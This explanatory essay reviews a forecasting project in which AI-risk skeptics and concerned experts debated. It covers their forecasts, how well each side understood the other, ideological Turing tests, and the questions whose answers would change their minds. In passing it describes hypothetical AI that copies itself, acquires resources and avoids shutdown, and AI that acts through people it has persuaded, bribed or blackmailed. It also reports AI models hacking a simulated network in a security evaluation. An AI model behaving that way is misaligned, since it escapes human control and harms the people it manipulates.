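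The last row has only ten self-described experts, and the fall there comes from just two of them, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is clearer and fits the institute's result. By the end of the 2023 exchange, nearly everyone in it would have belonged in the bottom two rows, where people seldom changed their answers.

Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterward the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones. The newcomers had moved away from the experts, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion that they were learning what the experts already knew. They may have been responding to a good speaker, or to the only side that had a speaker, and some may have felt pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. As in AI Impacts' polls, some people may also have changed their answers because someone asked them twice.

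Respondents to the Harvard survey also had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption rules out the main reason concerned participants gave for lowering their forecasts in 2023. An audience member who left expecting governments to step in could not have shown this by choosing a lower number.

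## Did the two groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main reason the skeptics and the concerned experts disagreed. Much of their evidence comes from a survey at the end of the project, which included the question "What do you think are the best three arguments put forward by each side?" Participants answered for their own side and for the other. The researchers grouped the answers under headings and compared the two sets.

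### The paired lists

This table shows the case for low risk. A dash means that the other list has no matching heading.

| What skeptics said for themselves | What the concerned said for them |
|---|---|
| Many different things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing a lot of people isn't |
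| Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical and have little evidence behind them |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There isn't enough evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | – |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | – |

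The first three rows match closely, and the fourth matches more loosely. The concerned group mostly described people noticing danger in time and learning by trial and error. The skeptics also expected research to improve alignment, and one of them, alias James, thought AI experts undervalue guardrails that are very good but not perfect.

The two gaps are smaller than they look, because some concerned participants did mention those arguments. Vincent wrote that transformative AI would require economic growth far beyond anything seen before, and that such growth was unlikely even with big advances. This is close to the skeptics' point about timing, but the researchers classified it under the lack of evidence. Zoe wrote that killing everyone probably requires an AI that "actively wants to kill everyone", which is close to the skeptics' point about harm.

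The concerned group's version of the skeptics' case differed in emphasis from the skeptics' own. Among the answers that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, five skeptics mentioned the number of steps, five mentioned timing, two mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone, and two mentioned the weakness of theory. In the quoted answers where the concerned group stated the skeptics' case, six people mentioned weak evidence, five mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone, and two mentioned the number of steps. The quotes are examples, so these counts are rough, but they suggest that the concerned group expected skeptics to rely more on the difficulty of killing everyone than they did.

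The case for high risk looks like this:

| What the concerned said for themselves | What skeptics said for them |
|---|---|
| Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been very fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Alignment is a hard problem that nobody knows how to solve | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI labs and others incautious | Incentives may make AI developers less cautious |
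| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Base rates (how often similar things have happened before) are hard to use for a transformative technology | Base rates and other forecasting tools are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
| Survival would require many things to go right, many of which seem unlikely | – |
| – | Powerful and poorly understood technology is inherently risky |
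| Given much less often | People should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones |

Five of the concerned group's six headings have a close counterpart, so the skeptics were evidently not arguing against a caricature. Blake, a skeptic, wrote his answers in character. Speaking for the concerned, he complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and said they had given no convincing reason to set instrumental convergence aside. He then spoke for his own side, accusing the concerned of spending too much time in silos and comparing their scenarios to fears about the Y2K bug.

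The skeptics favored the precautionary argument because they could accept it completely and still forecast a 0.1% risk. It is about what people should do, while most of the other arguments are about what will happen. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The skeptics seem to have chosen the argument for concern that had persuaded them. The concerned group had little use for it, because someone who puts the risk at 20% doesn't need a principle about unlikely dangers.

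### What the skeptics left out

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival needs many things to go right. The skeptics' first argument was the reverse, that extinction needs many things to go wrong.

As with Birnbaum's six steps, the default outcome depends on whether the argument lists a long chain of events needed for extinction or a long series of successes needed for survival. The concerned side has to defend every item on the first list, while the skeptic has to defend every item on the second.

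Two people can agree about one step and draw very different conclusions from it. Suppose both give alignment a 50% chance of failing. The first thinks extinction also requires a misaligned AI to try to kill everyone and to succeed, and she gives each of these a 5% chance. Her estimate is 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.1%. The second thinks humanity can't survive unless alignment succeeds, so his estimate is at least 50%, and higher if other things must also go right. Both would write "alignment is hard" in a survey, and a researcher would count their answers as a match.

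A skeptic can know every part of the concerned group's argument and still miss how the parts fit together. Soares made the same point to Carlsmith, and it is one of the main reasons the most pessimistic people give such high estimates of the risk.

It is less clear that the argument mattered much to this group. Rosenberg and colleagues support that heading with one quotation, Yael's "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival depends on several things all happening. The group's final median estimate of catastrophe was 20%, so most members thought survival much more likely. If they also believed that survival needs many things to go right, they must have thought most of those things likely. For example, three requirements with a 93% chance each give about an 80% chance of survival. The skeptics may have left the argument out because few of their opponents used it.

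Other commenters argued about which side should have to prove its case. One said that nobody has built artificial general intelligence, and that no technology able to kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy. On this view, a skeptic can point to the historical record, while the concerned need a theory, with several steps, of why the future will be different. The commenter who had held it against the concerned side that skeptics did not change their minds was more moved by a very short argument than by any complicated one. That argument was that a new class of agents more powerful than people could end up on top, as has happened in the history of empires. It makes loss of control look fairly normal without a long chain of reasoning. People's sense of the default outcome depends a good deal on which history they have in mind.

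### What the survey can't show

Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how similar the lists were. They knew which side had written each answer, and they compared their own headings, which are broader than the answers. One sentence from Stella, about long lines of reasoning without direct evidence, appears under two headings, so it supports two of the matches between the lists. Vincent's point about growth could have filled one of the gaps if the researchers had put it under a different heading. Another team might have found more or less agreement, by an unknown amount.

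Another problem is that the question asked for the "best" arguments put forward by the other side, so people may have named the ones they found strongest rather than the ones the other side relies on. This blurs the difference between a steelman and an ideological Turing test. A skeptic who understood the concerned group perfectly might still have named precaution because he thought it was their best argument. The mismatches are therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding. The matches would be better evidence of understanding if the researchers had asked what the other side would say.

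Readers could probably have guessed which group wrote some of the answers. Flint, a skeptic, wrote of "super-sentient" AI when stating both his own side's case and the concerned group's. None of the quoted answers from concerned participants uses the word, and the basic case for concern doesn't require AI to be sentient. Eve, another skeptic, wrote that instrumental convergence was "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions", which sounds like someone conceding a point. Wesley, a concerned participant, gave the skeptics' argument that killing everyone is hard and added that a few survivors would keep the event from meeting the forecasting question's definition, which makes the argument sound like a technicality.

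The skeptics' case for their own side suggests a more serious misunderstanding. Claire wrote that AI was just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent. Most worried people would say this misses their point, because instrumental convergence is supposed to make AI dangerous without any malice. Her group could list instrumental convergence among its opponents' best arguments, but at least one member was answering a different argument. Flint's answer was better on this point because he mentioned an AI that might destroy nearly everything to reclaim the atoms.

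There was also no such survey at the start. The skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and then read a good deal about AI risk, so they might have written much the same list before their first call with an opponent. The final lists can't show whether either side learned anything about the other from eight weeks of argument.

The most direct check would have been to ask people whether the other side understood them. Rosenberg and colleagues say they did not do this during the project. They asked instead what participants thought of the other group in general:

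| | Satisfied or very satisfied | Dissatisfied or very dissatisfied | Total in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, about the concerned | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| Concerned, about the skeptics | 6 | 3 | 11 |

Just over half of the concerned group were satisfied, and more than a quarter were not. It's hard to tell from these figures how well the groups understood each other, because a person can be satisfied with polite opponents and still feel misunderstood, or be dissatisfied with opponents who understood everything but did not change their minds. In additional comments, some participants said the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

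To its credit, the project used two forms of the recognition test, though neither produced a score. In the video calls, participants had to summarize an opponent's views to that opponent, who could object to a bad summary at once. The researchers also showed participants some of their results and received suggested corrections to their account of the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues allow that some misunderstanding may have remained, or that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Their evidence shows that both groups knew the other's main points. It is much weaker on whether each group could reason from those points as the other does, and an inability to do so could explain why their forecasts continued to differ.

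### Experiments that ran the test

Researchers have run versions of the ideological Turing test on other subjects, and these show what the institute's survey was missing.

It lacked a baseline for how often people reject statements written by their own side. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, recounts a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons with students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") or opposed it ("doves"). Students wrote statements that a typical hawk or dove on campus would endorse, and a second group of students said whether they agreed with the statements written for their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 hawk statements by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of 40 by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 dove statements by hawks and 8 of 40 by other doves. Because people often disagree with what their own side writes,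 only the difference between the two numbers measures misunderstanding. That difference was five statements for hawks and one for doves.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used the same idea on a larger scale. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of three disputes: veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Then 1,200 other people rated the reasons on a seven-point scale without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed the "relative" test if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons written by their own side. About 54% of these reasons passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

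Brand and colleagues also tried an "absolute" test, in which a reason passed if real holders of the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. Vegans looked much worse at impersonation by this measure, with 32% of their reasons passing against 71% for non-vegans. But non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' reasons only 4.49 on average, close to "neither agree nor disagree". The vegans had therefore written for an audience that was hard to please, and the two groups tied on the relative test.

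The institute could have made a similar comparison between two concerned participants' lists. Yael's list included the argument about survival, and apparently few of the others did. If the concerned experts' lists varied a lot, a skeptic's list could differ from most of them and still pass for one of theirs.

Brand and colleagues asked what reasons an opponent "might give" and deliberately did not ask for good ones. But they made the task easier by removing insults before anyone rated the reasons. For example, one writer described vaccine refusers as "idiots" who think vaccines will make them magnetic, and the raters saw only a first-person version of the belief.

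They expected people who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, to do better, but found no evidence of this. On the absolute test for veganism, such people did worse. The measure of experience was crude because people reported it themselves, and an argument at dinner is very different from a moderated call. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 80 hours of work in the eight-week exchange as evidence of understanding.

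There is some evidence that living among people who hold a view makes it easier to pass as one of them. *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research (2019)* describes games in several countries in which non-Christians tried to pass as Christians. The researchers expected this to be easier where Christianity is part of everyday life and harder in secular countries, and apart from some anomalies, the results matched their expectation. If AI risk works the same way, the concerned should have an advantage, because most people they meet outside their own circle don't share their worry. But Brand and colleagues had thought minorities such as vegans might do better for this reason, and found that they didn't.

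### Why a short summary is easy to fake

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports an experiment in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half of them were lying and could earn a bonus by fooling most readers. Then 746 other partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, also for money. They did no better than chance, even when judging statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. A statistical model could tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways the readers didn't detect.

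This result supports the institute's conclusion by analogy. Democrats and Republicans can apparently describe each other quite well and still disagree, so it wouldn't be strange if skeptics and concerned experts did too. But the result also shows that a short text proves little. One reader objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't very different unless someone can ask the writer questions. Many answers in the institute's survey were shorter than a sentence. If 100 words can fool people who hold the view, a phrase like "alignment is unsolved" can't show much about its writer.

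People don't always pass, even in writing. For *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid Americans on both sides of the health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. Experimental History reports that they did this badly, and suggests that the subject may explain the difference, or that listing arguments is harder than writing a whole statement. If listing is harder, the matches between the skeptics' and the concerned group's lists are a little more impressive.

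Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, came closer to what that reader wanted. They had 203 participants, mostly students, argue about divisive policies such as abortion laws. Some debated an opponent in an anonymous chat after 25 minutes of preparation, and others only wrote a statement. The researchers told some participants to defend their own view and others to defend the opposite one. Judges then decided who had made the better argument and who was pretending, and participants won only if they succeeded on both counts. A pretender therefore couldn't win with a strong argument that no real supporter would make, or by convincingly imitating a supporter who argues badly.

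People who wrote for the other side also moved toward its view by 0.91 standard deviations, which is a large shift. Most of the shift remained when the researchers asked again, typically about four weeks later. People who wrote for their own side hardly moved. The writing group had only 52 people, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain, and some may have wanted to seem consistent with what they had just written.

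The skeptics and concerned experts summarized each other's views, but the project didn't require anyone to argue as the other side. Perhaps their forecasts would have moved more if it had, though that wouldn't necessarily mean they understood each other better. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, people whose impersonations convinced the judges did not change their own views more than people who performed badly. If better understanding had caused the change, the best impersonators should have changed their views the most.

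### A version for AI risk

A proper test could use Caplan's chat-room format. One skeptic would pose as a concerned expert among five real ones, other concerned experts would vote on who the impostor was, and then the groups would swap roles. Voters who were only guessing would find the impostor one time in six, so an impostor picked by about 17% of voters would pass. Testing all 22 participants would take 22 sessions and require judges who hadn't spent two months reading everyone's posts.

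The questions would matter more than the opening statements. A judge might ask, "Would you still be worried if we knew that an AI had no wish to hurt anyone?" A skeptic who had learned only the headings might say no, while one who understood instrumental convergence would say yes. In the other direction, a skeptical judge might ask a concerned expert why 2100 is too soon when AI already does so much. An expert who thought the skeptics' case was mainly about the difficulty of killing everyone might have little to say.

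## What still divided the groups, and what has happened since?

If the skeptics and the concerned experts mostly knew each other's arguments, something else kept their forecasts apart. They may have expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case they should disagree less once those years have passed. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

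Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

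### How far an answer should move one person

The first measure, value of information, is how much someone expects to learn about the risk of catastrophe from the answer to a question. A question scores well only if the person is unsure of the answer and the answer would change their forecast. For example, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. But skeptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from finding out whether it happened.

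Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and there is a 20% chance of some good news by 2030. The good news would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two has to equal the current forecast:

> 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Anyone who expects their forecast to go up on average should raise it now. One skeptic noticed this during the project, after saying on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," the skeptic thought, and raised it from one in a hundred million to one in ten million, and later to one in a million.

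To score a question, the researchers measured the distance *D* between the new forecast and the old one on a logarithmic scale, then averaged over the two answers:

> D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))
>
> value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast after yes, current forecast) + P(no) × D(forecast after no, current forecast)

They compared each question's score with that of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. The question in the example scores about 5% of what the crystal ball does. The median concerned participant's best question also scored about 5%, and the median skeptic's best scored about 9.5%.

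A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect their forecast to change much less. The chance of a discovery, multiplied by the forecast after it, can't be more than 0.1%. So they can give at most a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise their forecast to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to one that would raise it to 20%. Higher chances would contradict their current forecast. A skeptic who doesn't expect to move much may therefore just be consistent, and any narrowing that people can expect in advance has to come mostly from the concerned side.

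### The best shared crux

The second measure, value of discrimination, compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. It is positive if they should expect to disagree less and negative if they should expect to disagree more.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question, in one of its two versions, was the most useful for 49. The next best question was the most useful for only seven.

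Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated the effect with the pair whose score was the median, Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant:

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining their odds gives about 22%, and weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48, apparently because the researchers found a 5.35% fall in disagreement on their logarithmic scale and applied that percentage to the original gap of 22.7 points. Either way, the best shared crux would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

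If the three abilities were found by 2030, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's level of worry would hardly change. Their views would converge only if nobody had found the abilities by then.

Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but gave that answer only a 1% chance. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, worrying that a single mistake could release an AI that spreads like a virus and works in secret. Several skeptics would therefore take a real demonstration seriously, which fits their complaint that the case for risk is too theoretical.

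The concerned group disagreed about whether a yes would be bad news. Eight of the 11 would raise their forecasts, but three would lower them, including Ume, who would go from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a hostile system with these abilities would be foolish to show them to testers unless it could already win, so a system that did show them would probably be aligned. James, a skeptic, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that a yes would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

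These conditional forecasts are fragile, and people may not know very well what would change their minds. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet several lowered them that spring because governments were paying more attention.

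### Whose change of mind would count?

Apart from the shared crux, the two groups would learn most from different events. The table shows four of the best questions for each group. Each forecast is the group's median, so a group's forecasts don't average exactly to its starting forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | | | |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
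| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause human extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| An AI, on its own initiative, heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| **Concerned** | | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% |
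| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Gus, a skeptic, explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, but much less than if alignment researchers did.

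If someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen good evidence, and you would expect it to persuade you too. Following them doesn't have to be tribal loyalty, but it makes the groups' disagreement harder to resolve. The question about alignment researchers was the most likely to widen that disagreement, because only the concerned group would react to the answer.

The five researchers are Christiano, Soares, Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo. Neither Christiano nor Soares sounded less worried in 2026. If neither halves his estimate by 2030, the other three would all have to halve theirs for the answer to be yes. A no now looks likely, and the concerned participants said that answer would make them more worried.

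Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing from whether the US economy grows at 4% a year, whether the US government requires tests of AI before release, or whether AI becomes a partisan issue.

A much larger boom would matter more, but people disagreed about what it would mean. The concerned group found it most informative to ask whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Their median forecast was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Vincent, a concerned participant, would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 60% after such growth, because it would mean AI had become very powerful. Stella, in the same group, would lower their estimate to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so such growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI. Across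 both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of more risk, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it made no difference.

### Similar odds over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, they asked everyone about AI causing human extinction, halving the population, or leaving people in the typical country with very low well-being. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

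| When one of these harms first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' medians add up to more than 100% because each row's median may come from a different person. Adding the first three rows instead also gives about 40%.

Part of this agreement comes from combining very different outcomes. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group (4% versus 2%) that people's misuse of AI would lead to very low well-being by 2100. A skeptic who fears surveillance states and a concerned expert who fears extinction could give the same total probability and still want different precautions.

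The groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Someone who expects the danger mainly after 2100 may think that people have decades to study AI and fix its faults, which someone who expects it by 2045 can't count on.

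The 405-year difference is surprising because both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%. They defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Skeptics thought the remaining tasks might be important and might need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group thought human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without robots could still act through computers or through people it had persuaded, bribed or blackmailed.

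The date is also hard to interpret. One reader of the results asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people still made the decisions but relied on trustworthy AI advisers, or if people gradually merged with machines. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

### Is distrust of theory a worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement was not specifically about AI. Both groups believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics applied this standard to the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

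*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a similar division. Skeptics tend to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient, while worried experts expect more abrupt change. Its figures come from both the 2022 tournament and the 2023 exchange, so they don't all describe the same people.

In one recorded call, Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that arguments for catastrophe ignored the world's complexity and that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley asked whether Blake would still rely on humanity's long record of survival if aliens arrived who were far smarter than humans and found oxygen poisonous. Blake didn't have a full answer. He doubted that people would invent adequate safeguards in time, and Wesley couldn't see how someone who believed that could put the risk as low as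 one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley then asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and said that hardly any random arrangement of the universe's atoms would contain living people.

The argument about random atoms is a poor guide, because nearly all the surprises in history have left most people alive. Wesley's argument about aliens is a better objection, because none of those surprises involved anything smarter than humans.

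The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The reader who had said that skeptics can point to the historical record doubted that this was a difference in worldview, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs theory to explain it, whatever they think of theory in general.

Another reader accepted the explanation but thought it did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when people have no alternative to making them. This reader had learned not to put much faith in such arguments from academic philosophy, where an argument with plausible premises often convinces its author and few others.

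The project has some evidence for each account. Concerned participants used precedents when they had them. One lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than he or she had thought. This suggests that they did not generally prefer theory to history.

On the other hand, the concerned would lower their forecasts to 2% if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Here the theory is reassuring, so the burden of arguing against precedent can't explain the difference. But the concerned worry partly because alignment is unsolved, which would give them a particular reason to react. The concerned side would also choose the experts. A better test would be whether the same people disagree about theory on other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested this as future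 research.

### The near-term forecasts so far

The 2022 tournament gives some early evidence about whose habits work better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) shows how likely each group thought the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
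| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, about ten years too late, and the median expert had expected it in 2030, about five years too late.

But the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and the real amount was far below both forecasts. In all these examples, the experts expected faster change. They were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, which helps to explain why the two groups were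 about equally accurate overall.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is therefore a good starting point for most questions, but it was a bad one in these four AI cases.

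One of the 2023 cruxes has since been resolved in the same way. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. AI did it in 2026. Neither group had expected the answer to change its forecasts of catastrophe much, and the median skeptic had expected to learn nothing from it.

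They could reasonably react more than that, because they had forecast each crux separately. A skeptic who has been surprised several times in the same direction has reason to doubt the argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI, but those surprises wouldn't affect the argument that AI has no reason to kill everyone.

The institute's June 2026 update on AI timelines suggests that experts and superforecasters now broadly agree about timing. The institute asked a panel when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates aren't comparable with 2045 and 2450, because AI could outperform people at office work long before it had more power than them. The panel's experts also may not share the concerned group's views.

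### The shared crux in December 2026

The question about evaluators remains open until the end of 2030. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It had less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training. This falls short of concluding that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

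In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, in every run they completed. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't settle the crux either, because it only concerns hacking, but it makes one part of a "yes" answer easier to imagine. Zoe, a concerned participant who gave the question a low probability, had argued that a model would need to find other computers to run on, perhaps by hacking into them, which seemed quite hard.

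Evaluators may also disagree about what counts as avoiding shutdown. A model might only have to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives when someone deletes another, or it might have to do something much harder and break into secure private data centers that have the specialized equipment the largest models need. If evaluators reach different conclusions, a panel will decide what most of them believe.

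None of this shows whether any of the 22 participants has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check scored forecasts from 2022 and did not collect new estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also gave the participants aliases, so even if one of them has publicly announced a new estimate, readers would have trouble matching it to a forecast from 2023. The participants' own predictions suggest that even a yes would leave the groups apart, because it would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 1%, still below the 2.4% that the least worried member of the concerned group gave at the end of the project.
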